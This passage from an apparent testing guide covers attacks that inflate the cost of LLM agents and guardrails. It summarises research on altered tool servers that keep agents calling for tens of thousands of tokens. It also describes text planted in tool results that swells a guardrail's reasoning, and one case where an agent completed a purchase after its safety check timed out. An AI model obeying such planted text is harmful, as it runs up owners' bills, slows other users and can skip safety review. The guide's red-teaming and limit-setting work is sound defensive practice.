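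The tests covered six open models on 464 tasks from two collections, ToolBench and BFCL. Under attack, average output exceeded 60,000 tokens per task in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and collection. The exception, Mistral Large on BFCL, had the largest increase, from 87 tokens to 57,255, a factor of 658. The smallest increase was about 66-fold, for Seed-32B on ToolBench. It wrote 85,037 tokens under attack, more than Mistral Large, but it also wrote more on ordinary tasks.

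Each call in these tests could produce at most 16,384 tokens. The totals are higher because the limit applied to each call separately. An agent that makes six calls can write more than 98,000 tokens without exceeding the limit.

Most tasks still succeeded. Agents completed between 84% and 100% of tasks with ordinary servers. With the altered servers, they made a long chain of calls and still gave a correct final answer on between 76% and 96% of tasks. The largest gap between the two rates was 19 percentage points, so the attack interfered with some models. For the others, checking the final answers would have revealed few problems.

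The attack also slowed other work on the same machine. The researchers ran 25 tasks at once on a server with eight H200 data-centre processors. While the agents used the altered tools, an ordinary workload on the server ran at about half its usual speed.

A tester can check for this weakness without the automated search by changing a stub's text by hand and seeing whether the agent follows it. Even a hand-written version of the altered server drew between 33,000 and 71,000 tokens, although fewer tasks showed the intended behaviour and ended correctly.

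The experiments used a simulator that returned prepared results, and each task needed only one tool. Zhou and colleagues warn that production agents may behave differently. The attacker also has to control a server that the agent uses, which is harder than leaving text on a web page. A company that runs all its own tools is more likely to have trouble with a faulty tool than with an attacker. For example, a report generator might never finish and keep returning a message to check again.

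### How costs grow over many turns

The factor of 658 counts only the tokens the model wrote, but an agent usually also resends its whole history at each turn. If every turn adds a tokens to the history, the model reads a tokens on the first turn, 2a on the second and n × a on turn n. The total over n turns is

**a + 2a + … + na = a × n(n + 1) / 2**

If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads 110,000 tokens over 10 turns and 10.1 million over 100, so the input costs about 92 times as much. If the model writes 500 of each turn's 2,000 tokens, its output over 100 turns is 50,000 tokens. At the invented prices, that output costs 50 cents and the input costs $20.20. Most of the bill for a long agent session is therefore for rereading the history.

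The formula gives a rough estimate of what the 658-fold increase leaves out. Suppose the agent wrote its 57,255 tokens in six equal calls and then gave a short answer. Each later call would read everything written before it, for a total of about 200,000 input tokens. At the invented prices, that would add 40 cents to the 57 cents of output.

Prompt caching reduces this cost. The provider stores its work on the beginning of a prompt and charges less when the next prompt begins in the same way. Suppose it charges a fraction c of the normal price for stored tokens. The session then costs as much as reading

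**a × n + c × a × n(n − 1) / 2**

tokens at full price. The first term is the new material, and the second is the repeated history. The last column of this table assumes a 90% discount, so c is 0.1.

| Turns | Tokens read | Input cost without caching | Input cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110,000 | $0.22 | $0.06 |
| 100 | 10.1 million | $20.20 | $2.38 |
| 200 | 40.2 million | $80.40 | $8.76 |

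Caching makes long sessions much cheaper, but doubling the number of turns from 100 to 200 still multiplies the cost by almost four. A test can also lose the caching discount, because stored work expires, often within minutes, and a change near the start of the history makes everything after it count as new. If a slow tool delays turn 100 until the stored work has expired, reading the history costs 40 cents instead of about 4. Testers can check for this with a stub that waits longer than the expiry time.

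Many agents shorten their history when it becomes too long by dropping old messages or replacing them with a summary. If the history in this example never exceeds 50,000 tokens, the model reads about 4.4 million tokens over 100 turns instead of 10.1 million. Once the history reaches that limit, costs rise in proportion to the number of turns. However, each summary requires an extra model call and changes the history, which loses part of the caching discount. The tester should run some sessions long enough to trigger this shortening.

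OWASP gives an example of a session in which the cost of one turn rises from $0.001 to $0.50. If each turn adds the same amount of text, the cost of reading the history rises in proportion to the turn number, so this increase would take 500 turns. At $0.50 per million input tokens, the history would grow by 2,000 tokens per turn to reach a million, and the whole session would cost about $125. A tool that returns a million tokens at once could make a turn cost $0.50 at the start of a session. The tests should include both cases, because a limit on the number of turns would prevent only the first.

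### When the safety check becomes expensive

Many agents send each proposed action to a guardrail, here a second model that decides whether the action is safe. The guardrail often reads the same pages and tool results as the agent, so text planted in them reaches the guardrail too. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, produced text that made eight guardrail models write 13 to 63 times as much reasoning as they did for harmless text of equal length. The paper describes this as an increase in tokens, but the experiment measured the reasoning in characters.

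Tests with typed prompts reveal little about this weakness. The researchers also tested one guardrail with texts produced by six earlier methods, including Engorgio, ReasoningBomb, ThinkTrap and OverThink, and none increased the guardrail's reasoning by more than 20%. A guardrail is instructed to judge the text it reads, so it may note that a page contains a puzzle without trying to solve it.

The researchers also tested complete agents, and this time they counted tokens. In a system of several cooperating agents, planted text raised the guardrail's token use 9.7-fold on average when it was in a tool's output, but only 1.6-fold when it was in the user's own instruction. The largest single increase, about 116-fold, was not typical. One check took more than 12 minutes, and other agents waiting for the same guardrail were each delayed by about two minutes.

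A guardrail may run before every action, which multiplies the tokens used in each check by the number of actions. In a test of ten online shopping tasks, the guardrail's average use rose from 793 to 31,203 tokens per task. The tester therefore needs to count the agent's and the guardrail's tokens separately and include both in the total.

The tester should also record what the application does when a check takes too long. With a 30-second limit, Zhou and colleagues found that an agent set to continue after a timeout completed a purchase even though its safety review had not finished. When set to block the action instead, the agent blocked 34 of 55 actions and completed three of the ten tasks, compared with five in ordinary use. Ten tasks are too few to estimate rates precisely, but they show that a slow check can also cause a safety failure.

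### Testing the whole path

In *AESOP*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2026) showed the value of testing chained models together. They attacked image-processing pipelines made up of specialised models rather than chatbots. In a typical pipeline, the first model finds objects in a picture, and software sends each object to another model chosen by the object's type. The amount of computation depends on how many objects the first model reports and which models process them.

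The attack makes small changes to the picture. To choose them, it estimates how much an attacker could increase each component's computation, adds up these estimates along each path, and picks the path with the highest total. It then searches for changes that send as much work as possible down that path. The attack produced the 2,407-fold increase in computation mentioned earlier, measured in arithmetic operations, on a pipeline for monitoring an expressway. Time per picture rose 263-fold. On the same pipeline, the best of three methods that attacked only the first model increased computation 117-fold.

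Stressing one component can reduce the whole system's computation. Phantom Sponges, one of the single-model methods, is meant to make the first model produce far more detections. On a smart-home pipeline, it reduced total computation to 73% of normal, because the extra work never reached the most compute-intensive models.

Another of Li and colleagues' experiments casts doubt on their claim that the choice of path explains the whole gap between 2,407 and 117. On a wildlife-monitoring pipeline, their attack reached a factor of 2,029 when it chose a path and 1,915 when it didn't, while the best single-model method reached only 22. Most of the advantage on that pipeline must have come from some other part of the attack.

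The largest factors are also a poor guide to real systems because the five main pipelines used untrained models and the attacker had full access to their weights. When the researchers developed the changes on a different model, the factors fell to between 3.6 and 58. They built a traffic-monitoring pipeline from trained models, and constant attack cut its speed from 0.578 pictures a second to 0.006.

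Chatbots and agents often have similar branches. Suppose a small model sorts incoming messages, sending most to a cheap answering model at half a cent per message and a few to a research agent at 50 cents. A message that makes the sorting model write 2,000 extra tokens adds 2 cents at the hypothetical price. A short message that goes to the research agent adds about 50 cents, even though the sorting model behaves normally. A test of the sorting model alone would flag the first message but miss the more expensive one.

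The tester can estimate each path's cost by multiplying the number of calls to each component by the cost per call and adding the results. The tester should start with the path that has the highest plausible total. After testing that path's sources one at a time, the tester should combine the worst document, tool and guardrail fixtures in one run. The combined cost may be higher than expected from the separate results, because the agent rereads a long tool result on every later turn, and the guardrail may read it before every action.

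## Confirming and ranking what the search finds

A search gives the tester a list of hits, which are inputs that produced a large bill at least once. Some are ordinary prompts that happened to get a long reply, and others are duplicates or errors in the records. The tester has to remove these before asking anyone to fix anything.

### Why the worst hit looks worse than it is

A single search score is unreliable because the length of a model's replies to the same prompt can vary greatly by chance. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) generated 100 replies to each of 1,000 real chat prompts. On average, a prompt's 90th-percentile reply length was 4.62 times its median, and its 99th-percentile length was 10.77 times its median. At the second ratio, a harmless prompt with a median of 300 tokens would produce a reply of more than 3,200 tokens about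 once in 100 runs.

*Robust Length Prediction* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports less variation. For each of its six example prompts, the longest of the repeated replies was two to four times the median length. Prompts that usually get replies of only a few words may explain part of the gap, since they can raise an average of ratios.

A search makes this worse because it keeps whatever scored highest. Suppose 100 prompts all have a median reply of 2,000 tokens, and about two-thirds of replies fall between 1,200 and 3,300. If the tester runs each prompt once, the longest reply will typically be about 7,000 tokens, although the prompt behind it is no more expensive than the other 99. (This assumes that lengths follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The real distributions have more very long replies, so the error would be larger.)

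Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured it in programs that repeatedly rewrite a model's instructions and keep the version that scores best on a set of questions. With 16 questions, the final version's score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than its accuracy on questions the search had never used. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The paper measured accuracy, but a search for long replies selects its winners in the same way.

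The remedy is to discard the search score and use only fresh runs. In Hu and Tang's experiments, scoring the starting and final versions on 64 questions not used in the search removed the average bias from the reported gain, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. The 26-fold increase that Wang and colleagues reported for their genetic search may be partly due to luck, because the search scored each candidate with only one query.

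### How many reruns are enough

Rerunning the hits in two rounds takes the least compute. The tester might run the 50 best hits three times each under the live settings, drop those whose median is close to the benign baseline, and then run the worst ten another 20 times each. The report should give the median, the 95th percentile and the share of runs that hit the cap, using only those final 20 runs per input.

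Twenty runs give a usable median. The true median lies between the sixth and fifteenth values, in order of length, with about 96% confidence. They are less useful for the 95th percentile, because the chance that they include even one reply above it is only

**1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%**

Raising that chance to 95% takes 59 runs. Under a 16,000-token cap and at the invented price of $10 per million output tokens, 60 runs cost at most $9.60. That is affordable for the few worst chat prompts.

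If more than 5% of runs hit the cap, the 95th percentile equals the cap, and if more than half do, the median does too. The share of runs that hit the cap is then the most informative of the three figures. Even if none of 20 runs hits the cap, the true share could be as high as 14%. Feiglin and colleagues also reported the shares of replies that reached 1,000 and 3,000 tokens under their 5,000-token cap, which shows how reply lengths are distributed below it.

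Reruns are still necessary with the temperature set to zero. *RCCM* (2026) repeated an experiment with small open models at temperature zero, using the same random seed and software. Only 230 of the 960 new replies matched the originals word for word.

Agents vary even more from run to run. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of 500 programming tasks. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest, but some runs used up to 30 times as many tokens as others on the same task. If one run of an agent task can cost $8.40, sixty runs would cost up to $504, so a tester may have to do only ten runs and list every result instead of quoting a percentile.

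### Reducing the input

Once reruns have confirmed a hit, the tester should find out which part of the input causes it. The method comes from software testing, where programmers cut down a file that crashes a program until only the cause is left:

1. The tester sets a threshold for the effect, for example a median of at least five times the baseline over five runs.
2. The tester removes half of the input and runs what is left.
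3. If the effect remains, the tester continues with the shorter input. If it disappears, the tester restores that half and tries removing the other.
4. When neither half can go, the tester removes smaller pieces, such as single paragraphs and then sentences.
5. When no single piece can go without losing the effect, the tester confirms the result with fresh runs, because the reduction has also been selecting among noisy scores.

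Running each shortened prompt once is not enough to show which part causes the long output. If a shortened prompt still reaches the cap in 60% of runs, a single run will fall short of it 40% of the time, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the removed text was the cause. The chance that five runs all fall short is about 1%. For a prompt of 12 paragraphs, removing each paragraph in turn and running each version five times costs at most $9.60 in output.

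Removing text can also increase the cost. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) stripped sections from the task descriptions it gave to coding agents. Cutting a full description down to a plain account of the problem raised token use by 29.7%, with an increase on every task measured. A tester who sees the cost rise during a reduction may also have found that the application handles vague requests badly. Replacing a paragraph with neutral text of the same length helps separate the effect of its content from the effect of a shorter prompt.

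Some inputs can barely be shortened. A string from a gradient search may stop working if you remove any one token, and in that case the whole string is the cause.

### Grouping hits into findings

Forty prompts that start the same repeating loop on the same path count as one finding, because one fix should deal with them all. The same prompt on two paths counts as two, since each path has its own limits and may belong to a different team.

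The likely cause is usually visible in the records. In a repeating loop, a few lines make up most of the output. A tool that never finishes produces a series of nearly identical calls, and when an agent keeps rereading its history, the input grows with every call. Bai and colleagues found that the more expensive runs of a task involved more repeated viewing and editing of the same files, so counting repeated actions is a good way to sort agent runs.

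A tester can check whether the hits in a group share the supposed cause by making one change that should remove it, such as making the stub tool finish on its first call. Any hit that is still expensive after the change belongs in another group.

### Measurement faults and their signs

| Sign in the records | Likely fault | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Many replies of exactly the same length | A cap, perhaps one the tester did not set | Read the stop reason in the response, then raise the cap on the staging copy |
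| Empty or short answers that took a long time | The records leave out reasoning tokens | Compare them with the provider's count of billed output |
| Long replies that match word for word and arrive almost at once | A cache returned a stored reply | Turn off the cache of replies |
| Every prompt's replies change length on the same day | The provider or a gateway switched the model | Rerun an ordinary prompt with a known length |
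| Bursts of zero-token replies during heavy testing | The script counted rate-limit errors as replies | Exclude errors and repeat those runs more slowly |

A reply length that suggests a token cap is often a power of two. The longest reply in one of Wang and colleagues' tests was 32,768 tokens (2¹⁵), so it probably hit a cap and might otherwise have continued.

*When the Knowledge Base Becomes the Gold Standard* (2026) describes a case that combined two of these faults. The study used a model for machine translation through an alias, a name that a provider can point to a different version. With the same code and prompts, the average output fell from 244 characters to 34, and 185 of 300 outputs came back empty. The model had begun reasoning before it answered, and the reasoning used up the 2,048-token limit. Even with a limit of 8,192, 34 documents didn't finish. A tester who measured only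 visible text would have recorded some of the most expensive replies as the cheapest.

Estimating tokens from the text with another model's tokeniser causes a much smaller error. When *OckBench* (2025) ran several mainstream tokenisers on one model's complete outputs, the totals differed by at most 10%. If the provider bills for three times as many tokens as the tester estimated, missing reasoning tokens are a much more likely cause than the choice of tokeniser.

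Rate-limit errors can hide a serious finding if the script records them as replies of zero tokens. Suppose 12 of 20 reruns fail with these errors and the other eight all reach the 16,000-token cap. The median reply length is then zero.

A measured token count gives a better estimate of cost than the cap does. In one test in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the cap from 1,024 tokens to 4,096 increased average use by only 2.9 tokens. Multiplying the cap by the price per token would have shown a fourfold increase in cost.

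### Ranking by what one account could cost in a day

To decide which finding to fix first, the owner can start by multiplying the cost of each finding's worst request by the number of such requests one account can send in a day. For example, an invented assistant has three paths: chat, document questions and a research agent. The token counts for the first two cover only output, while those for the research agent cover everything its models read and write.

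| | Chat | Document questions | Research agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign median (tokens) | 300 | 2,000 | 40,000 |
| Highest observed (tokens) | 16,000 | 32,000 | 2.1 million |
| Amplification factor | 53 | 16 | 52.5 |
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $10 | $4 (blended) |
| Worst request | $0.16 | $0.32 | $8.40 |
| Requests per account per day | 200 | 200 | 20 |
| **Worst cost per account per day** | **$32** | **$64** | **$168** |

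Chat has the highest amplification factor, mainly because its ordinary replies are so short. The agent's factor is slightly lower, and the factor for document questions is much lower. But chat has the lowest daily cost, and the agent has the highest.

The blended price of $4 per million tokens needs checking because it assumes that three-quarters of the tokens are input, at $2 per million for input and $10 per million for output. Input makes up a larger share of long runs, so their average price is lower. If input made up 95% of the worst run, that run would cost $5.04 instead of $8.40. The agent would still rank first, at about $101 a day.

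Reruns can also change the order. Suppose the agent's worst input uses 2.1 million tokens in only one of ten fresh runs, and the other nine average 300,000. The mean is then 480,000 tokens, or $1.92, and 20 requests cost about $38 a day. If the document prompt reaches 32,000 tokens every time, it now ranks first at $64 a day. This calculation has to use the mean because a day's bill is the sum of all its runs, and a few huge runs can make up most of it.

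Ten runs are too few to settle the ranking, however. With one long run in ten, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 45%, and at that rate the agent would cost about $88 a day and rank first again. Another 20 runs would cost about $38 on average, which is worth paying if the two fixes compete for the same engineer's time.

A daily figure for one account also understates the possible loss if an attacker can easily get more accounts. The attacker in *ReasoningBomb* uses several free-trial or flat-fee accounts, and ten of them could cost the owner of this assistant up to $1,680 a day. A single customer who pays a flat $20 a month could cost the owner up to $5,040 in 30 days on the agent path.

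When the owner runs the model on its own machines, processor time is a better basis for ranking than token prices. *ReasoningBomb* simulated a server on which 10% of requests were hostile and replies could run to about 32,000 tokens. The hostile requests took 64.3% of the computing time and roughly halved the rate at which the server handled ordinary ones. Each hostile request therefore took about 16 times as much computing time as an ordinary one.

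### What a finding should record

Somebody who wasn't involved in the test should be able to repeat it from the record. For the invented research agent, the record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Path | Research agent, started from the chat box, with web search and report tools on |
| Model and date | The full dated version name, and the days of the test |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning effort and version of the standing instructions |
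| Caps in force | 16,000 output tokens per call, with no limit on calls |
| Cause | The report tool keeps replying that the job is still in progress |
| Baseline | Median of 40,000 tokens over 50 ordinary research tasks |
| Repeats | Ten fresh runs with every result listed; mean 480,000 tokens, highest 2.1 million |
| Cost to the owner | $1.92 per request on average and $8.40 at worst |
| Attacker's cost | $30 to find the input, then nothing per request on a free account |
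| Answers | Correct in eight of the ten runs |
| Input | A reference number and a checksum, not the text |

The tester needs to record the exact model version. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026), for example, specifies the dated release of GPT-5.4 used. If the provider offers only an alias, the tester should record the alias and the date, and keep the full outputs, because nobody may be able to reproduce them later.

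Gu and colleagues also ask whether an attack has been tested against the defences in use. An input that a simple cap stops is a much smaller problem than one that stays expensive with every limit on.

### Storing expensive inputs and reporting them

The inputs can still be costly after the test if a model reads them. An engineer might paste one into a ticket that an assistant summarises, or save a poisoned project description where a coding agent will read it. The tester should therefore keep the inputs in an encrypted archive that only a few people can open, outside any folder, mailbox or search index that a model reads. Tickets and reports should give an input's reference number instead of its text. The test logs need the same protection because they also contain the inputs.

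Some findings are problems with the application, and others are problems with the provider's service. The application's owner is responsible for fixing a missing limit on the agent's calls. If a hosted model loops on an ordinary request, or the provider bills for output beyond the cap, the provider needs to know.

The tester should write to the provider's security contact and ask how to send the input before attaching it, because a model may sort the incoming mail. The report should include the shortest input that still works, the model version, the settings, the token counts, and the times and identifiers of a few requests, so that the provider can find those requests in its logs. The tester shouldn't run more large tests on the provider's service to strengthen the report, and should agree with the provider on a date for publishing the input.

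## Setting caps and path-specific limits

An owner can fix a problem such as the research agent's endless report job by repairing the tool, but that does nothing about inputs the search missed. A limit on the resources a request may use covers those too, because it doesn't depend on identifying the input.

Software outside the model enforces hard limits, such as an output cap. Soft limits, such as an instruction to answer briefly, only make shorter output more likely. Soft limits often lower the average bill, but the owner needs hard limits to calculate the most a request could cost.

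### What each limit bounds

| Hard limit | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Input length | Tokens the model reads in one call | The length of the reply |
| Output cap | Tokens the model writes in one call | Reading the prompt, and further calls |
| Reasoning budget, if software enforces it | Reasoning tokens | The visible answer |
| Time | How long a request can occupy a server | How much work it does in that time |
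| Number of tool calls | Actions in one run | The size of each result |
| Depth of tool calls | How many times one lookup can lead to another | The number of lookups at each level |
| Tokens or money per run | Everything an agent does for one request | The number of runs |
| Tokens or money per account | One account's total | The number of accounts |
| Total for untrusted traffic | What all unverified users can spend together | Which of them get served |

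Software can check input length before the model runs, so refusing an overlong prompt takes almost no computation. The count has to include standing instructions, retrieved documents and tool results as well as the user's message. If a tool returns a million tokens, the software should shorten the result before passing it to the model.

An output cap stops generation only after the model has read the whole prompt, so it doesn't reduce the cost of input. At the invented prices, reading a 200,000-token upload costs 40 cents, while a 12,000-token answer costs 12 cents.

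Where the software applies a limit also matters. In their survey, Gu and colleagues distinguish between caps on the work that enters an expensive stage and caps on the results that leave it. If an application lets the model write 16,000 tokens and then trims the text to 500 words for display, it has capped only the result, and its owner pays for all 16,000 tokens.

A time limit protects people and programs that can't wait, but it doesn't control cost reliably. At 100 tokens a second, a 60-second limit allows 6,000 tokens. If an attack slows the server to 25 tokens a second, the same limit allows only 1,500, and ordinary users lose replies that would normally finish in time. The application also has to cancel the request when time runs out, or the server may keep generating a reply that nobody is waiting for.

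### Which provider settings are hard limits

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer a hard cap that includes reasoning tokens. Their other controls on reasoning are soft, as OpenAI and Anthropic's *Extended thinking* explain:

| Setting | Hard or soft | Treatment of reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: maximum output tokens | Hard | Count towards the cap, as do visible and hidden formatting tokens |
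| OpenAI: reasoning effort | Soft | Guides how many the model uses |
| Anthropic: maximum tokens | Hard | Count towards the cap |
| Anthropic: thinking budget | Soft | Sets a target for them |
| Anthropic: effort | Soft | Guides how often and how deeply the model reasons |

Anthropic treats the thinking budget, which is set in tokens, as a target rather than a hard limit. When a model reasons between tool calls, the budget can exceed the output cap because it covers all the reasoning in a turn. According to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*, Claude Opus 4.7 and later models reject requests that set a thinking budget.

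An attacker can influence soft controls through the prompt. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* says that developers can encourage or suppress reasoning by adding a sentence to a user's message, and that the effect can depend on the exact wording. Any user can add such a sentence too. Lower effort is still worth trying on simple tasks, where it may save money without making the answers worse, but the owner shouldn't rely on it for protection.

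Changing the effort level mid-session also adds cost, because the provider can no longer reuse its stored work on the history. In the earlier example of a long agent session, losing the caching discount added about 36 cents to one turn, so lower effort would have to save 36,000 output tokens on that turn to break even.

Turning reasoning off isn't always possible. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests to do so. Anthropic turns reasoning on by default in Claude 5 and later models. For Claude Sonnet 5, Amazon Web Services' *Adaptive thinking* warns that leaving the setting out does not turn reasoning off and that a budget of zero produces an error. It advises customers to revisit the output cap on any application that previously ran without reasoning, since the old cap may leave too little room for an answer.

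OpenAI recommends that developers reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and answers when they first try its reasoning models, then adjust the figure to actual use. That allowance is sensible for measuring ordinary replies but expensive as a permanent cap. At 200 messages a day, one account could use $50 of output a day.

Some OpenAI models also have a "pro" mode that does more work on each answer, and OpenAI bills for all of that work. An owner who allows pro mode should use the staging copy to check whether the billed total stays within the cap.

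Other controls on length are less reliable than they seem. OpenAI lists stop sequences among the ways to shorten replies, meaning strings that end generation as soon as the model writes them. Software enforces the stop, but a model caught in a loop may never write the string.

A tool that connects to several providers through one interface can also drop a setting. Docker's *Thinking / Reasoning*, a guide to configuring models in such a tool, warns that each provider supports only some of the settings. An unsupported value may cause an error, be replaced with another value or have no effect.

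An owner can use one cheap request to check whether any provider's token cap, including Google's for its Gemini models, covers reasoning. The owner sets the cap to 1,000 tokens, sends a competition maths problem, and adds up the reasoning and answer tokens in the usage record. If the total is well over 1,000, the cap doesn't cover reasoning.

### Limits on a whole agent run

An output cap applies only to each call, and a run can still be expensive even with a limit on the number of calls. Suppose each call can read up to 200,000 tokens and write up to 16,000. One call can then cost 56 cents, and a run limited to 50 calls can cost $28. The agent in the three-path example cost $8.40 in its worst observed run, so a 50-call limit might not have stopped that run.

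Reasoning tokens can also become part of the history that an agent rereads. By default, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models can reuse their reasoning from earlier turns. If a model writes 16,000 reasoning tokens on its first turn, they cost 16 cents. Rereading them on each of the next 19 turns at the full input price adds 61 cents.

AWS recommends separate limits on steps, tokens per session, tool calls and history growth. Tool calls need their own limit because each one can add both a charge for the tool and the cost of reading its output.

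In a simulation of a poisoned source, Forcepoint gave an agent a call budget, a depth limit and a circuit breaker (software that stops a run when lookups multiply too quickly). These limits reduced the agent's tool calls from 500 to one and the cost from $10 to 2 cents.

The size of the saving depends on the call ceiling and price that Forcepoint chose. The agent also used a simulated lookup instead of a live website. Jyotika Singh, the Forcepoint researcher who described the test to SC Media, said the cost could have been orders of magnitude higher without the ceiling. The test doesn't show whether the limits were set well, because an agent that stops after one call has done very little research. The same settings might also stop an ordinary task, so an owner should run ordinary tasks under the proposed limits before relying on them.

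The simulation's branching topics also illustrate why a depth limit isn't enough by itself. If each lookup returns b new topics and the agent follows all of them to depth d, the number of lookups is

**1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ**

With three topics per lookup and a depth of 3, the agent makes 40 lookups. If a source returns ten topics each time, the same depth allows 1,111. Because the source controls how many topics each lookup returns, the owner needs to limit the total number of calls as well as the depth.

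To enforce a limit on tokens per run, the software has to check before each call that the call will fit within the remaining tokens. Suppose a run has a limit of 250,000 tokens and has used 240,000, and the next call would read 8,000. The software should cap that call's output at 2,000 tokens or skip the call. If it only counts tokens after each call, a call with a 16,000-token output cap could take the run to 264,000.

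Parallel calls can push a run further past its token limit. Microsoft describes a control system for agents that normally checks a local copy of the token count and updates the shared count just after each call, because this is faster. If ten parallel calls start before any of them updates the count, and each writes 16,000 tokens, the run could exceed its limit by about 160,000 tokens. Reserving each call's maximum beforehand and releasing what it doesn't use prevents this, but adds a short delay.

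Microsoft's system first tries to make the next call cheaper, for example by using a smaller model or a shorter prompt, and stops a run only as a last resort. That order is sensible because stopping a legitimate run interrupts the user's work, which may be what an attacker wants. The cheaper calls still need to count towards a hard limit, or the run could continue indefinitely.

### Limits for the three paths

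The invented assistant from the ranking example has three paths, and each needs its own limit. The owner can start by setting each limit somewhat above the 99th percentile of ordinary use, the level that 99% of past requests stayed within. As before, the first two columns count only output, while the agent's column counts everything its models read and write.

| | Chat | Document questions | Research agent |
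|---|---|---|---|
| Benign median (tokens) | 300 | 2,000 | 40,000 |
| 99th percentile (tokens) | 1,200 | 9,000 | 180,000 |
| **Limit per request (tokens)** | **1,500** | **12,000** | **250,000** |
| Worst request before | $0.16 | $0.32 | $8.40 |
| Worst request with the limit | $0.015 | $0.12 | $1.00 |
| Requests per account per day | 200 | 200 | 20 |
| Worst day before | $32 | $64 | $168 |
| **Worst day with the limit** | **$3** | **$24** | **$20** |

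The limits lower the worst daily cost of one account from $264 to $47 and would have cut off fewer than 1% of past ordinary requests on each path.

A single limit for all three paths would work badly. A 12,000-token cap on chat would allow spending of $24 a day instead of $3. A 1,500-token cap on document questions would cut off more than half of ordinary answers, because their median is 2,000 tokens.

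The $47 doesn't include the cost of input on the first two paths. With input limits of 2,000 tokens for chat and 20,000 for document questions, that could add as much as $8.80 a day. The agent's $20 assumes the blended price of $4 per million tokens, but a run that is almost all output could cost up to $2.50, so a limit of $1 per run would be safer than one of 250,000 tokens.

Estimating the 99th percentile takes more data than estimating the median. Fifty ordinary research tasks were enough for the agent's baseline, but they have only a 39% chance of including one above the true 99th percentile. About 300 tasks would raise that chance to 95%, and a reliable estimate needs considerably more. The owner should leave the tester's own prompts out of the data, since a few hundred deliberately expensive requests could raise the percentile and therefore the limit.

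### Who gets cut off

A limit that fewer than 1% of requests reach can still affect many users. If each request has a 1% chance of reaching the limit, a user who sends 20 requests a day has an 18% chance of reaching it on any given day and a 63% chance over five days.

Long replies are also more likely to go to people who ask for complete programs, upload long contracts or write in a language that takes more tokens per word. Suppose the limit cuts off 0.8% of all replies, all of them to the 4% of users who write in such a language. Those users then have one reply in five cut off, although the overall figure looks harmless. The owner should therefore check the share of cut-off replies by language, type of task and customer, and raise the limit for any group that needs more.

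A higher limit for everyone may be affordable on a cheap path. Doubling the chat limit to 3,000 tokens would add at most $3 per account per day, while doubling the agent's limit would add $20. Some of the agent's users have unusually difficult research tasks, so a separate, higher limit for trusted customers is better than raising the limit for everyone.

### What happens at the limit

The worst outcome for a legitimate user is a long wait with no answer. OpenAI marks a response that reaches the cap as incomplete and warns that this can happen before any visible text appears, in which case the customer still pays for the input and reasoning. A developer on OpenAI's forum, in *Silent failure when hitting max_output_tokens limit in Responses API*, described a chat application that showed no answer to a prompt that required complex reasoning. The developers eventually noticed that the stalled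 replies always contained exactly 2,048 output tokens, a default cap.

An application needs to recognise an incomplete response and do something useful with it. It has three main choices.

In a clean refusal, the software tells the user that the request was too large and suggests a smaller one. This is the right response to an overlong upload, because the software can refuse before spending any money. Once the model has reached an output cap, refusing saves no money and discards text that might have been useful. Refusing is still better than returning a partial answer if the reply is code or structured data that another program will read, since an incomplete version may be useless or cause an error.

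A partial answer is acceptable for a list, a draft or a summary if the application clearly marks it as incomplete. It is risky for advice, where an important warning may come last. An agent should return the results it has gathered and list the actions it has already taken, so that the user doesn't repeat them. It should also check its remaining allowance before starting a series of actions it might not finish.

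A paid extension lets the user decide whether a longer answer is worth the cost. It protects the owner from the cost of long replies to free accounts, but it also excludes people who can't pay, and some of them need long replies only because of their language. The owner could give every account five free extensions a month. Even if each allowed a full 16,000-token reply, five would cost at most 80 cents. The application shouldn't offer to continue a reply that has fallen into a loop, since the user would be paying for more repetition.

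Automatic retries can push a request past its limit. If the software retries an incomplete chat reply with a 3,000-token cap, one request can use 4,500 tokens, three times the intended maximum of 1,500. The first attempt and the retry should share one limit.

### What a lower cap does for other users

When a model runs on its owner's machines, a cap also limits how long one request can delay others. *ReasoningBomb* tested this in the traffic simulation mentioned earlier, which used 100 short factual questions as ordinary requests and ten of the paper's puzzles as hostile ones. The server had eight A100 processors and handled requests one at a time, in order of arrival.

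If a share f of requests is hostile and takes a share s of the computing time, each hostile request takes

**m = s / (1 − s) × (1 − f) / f**

times as long as an ordinary one. The earlier factor of 16, for 10% hostile traffic and a cap of about 32,000 tokens, is 0.643/0.357 × 0.9/0.1. The same calculation for the other caps gives these results:

| Output cap | Hostile share of computing time | Time per hostile request, relative to an ordinary one | Ordinary requests per minute, without and with the attack |
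|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 27.4% | 3.4× | 9.65 → 6.90 |
| 8,000 | 43.0% | 6.8× | 8.69 → 5.73 |
| 16,000 | 57.2% | 12× | 7.89 → 4.36 |
| 32,000 | 64.3% | 16× | 8.52 → 4.28 |

Halving the cap from 32,000 to 16,000 tokens helped only modestly, probably because many of the hostile replies ended before 32,000 anyway. Most of the benefit came from caps below 16,000. An owner can also use the formula to choose a target. To keep hostile requests to 20% of computing time when they make up 10% of traffic, each can take at most 2.25 times as long as an ordinary request. Even the 4,000-token cap would be too high to meet that target here.

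The factor of 16 is a rough estimate. Calculated from the simulation's figures, it is about 26 with 1% hostile traffic and about 18 with 5%. At 1%, so few requests were hostile that a single long reply could determine the result.

The two measures in the table also don't quite agree. If hostile requests took 64.3% of a busy server's time, the number of ordinary requests per minute should have fallen by about the same percentage, but it fell by only 50%. The remaining ordinary requests must have been quicker than average, taking about 5 seconds each instead of 7. Each hostile request took about 11.5 times as long as an ordinary request in the run without an attack. Real servers usually process many requests together, so the delays could be quite different.

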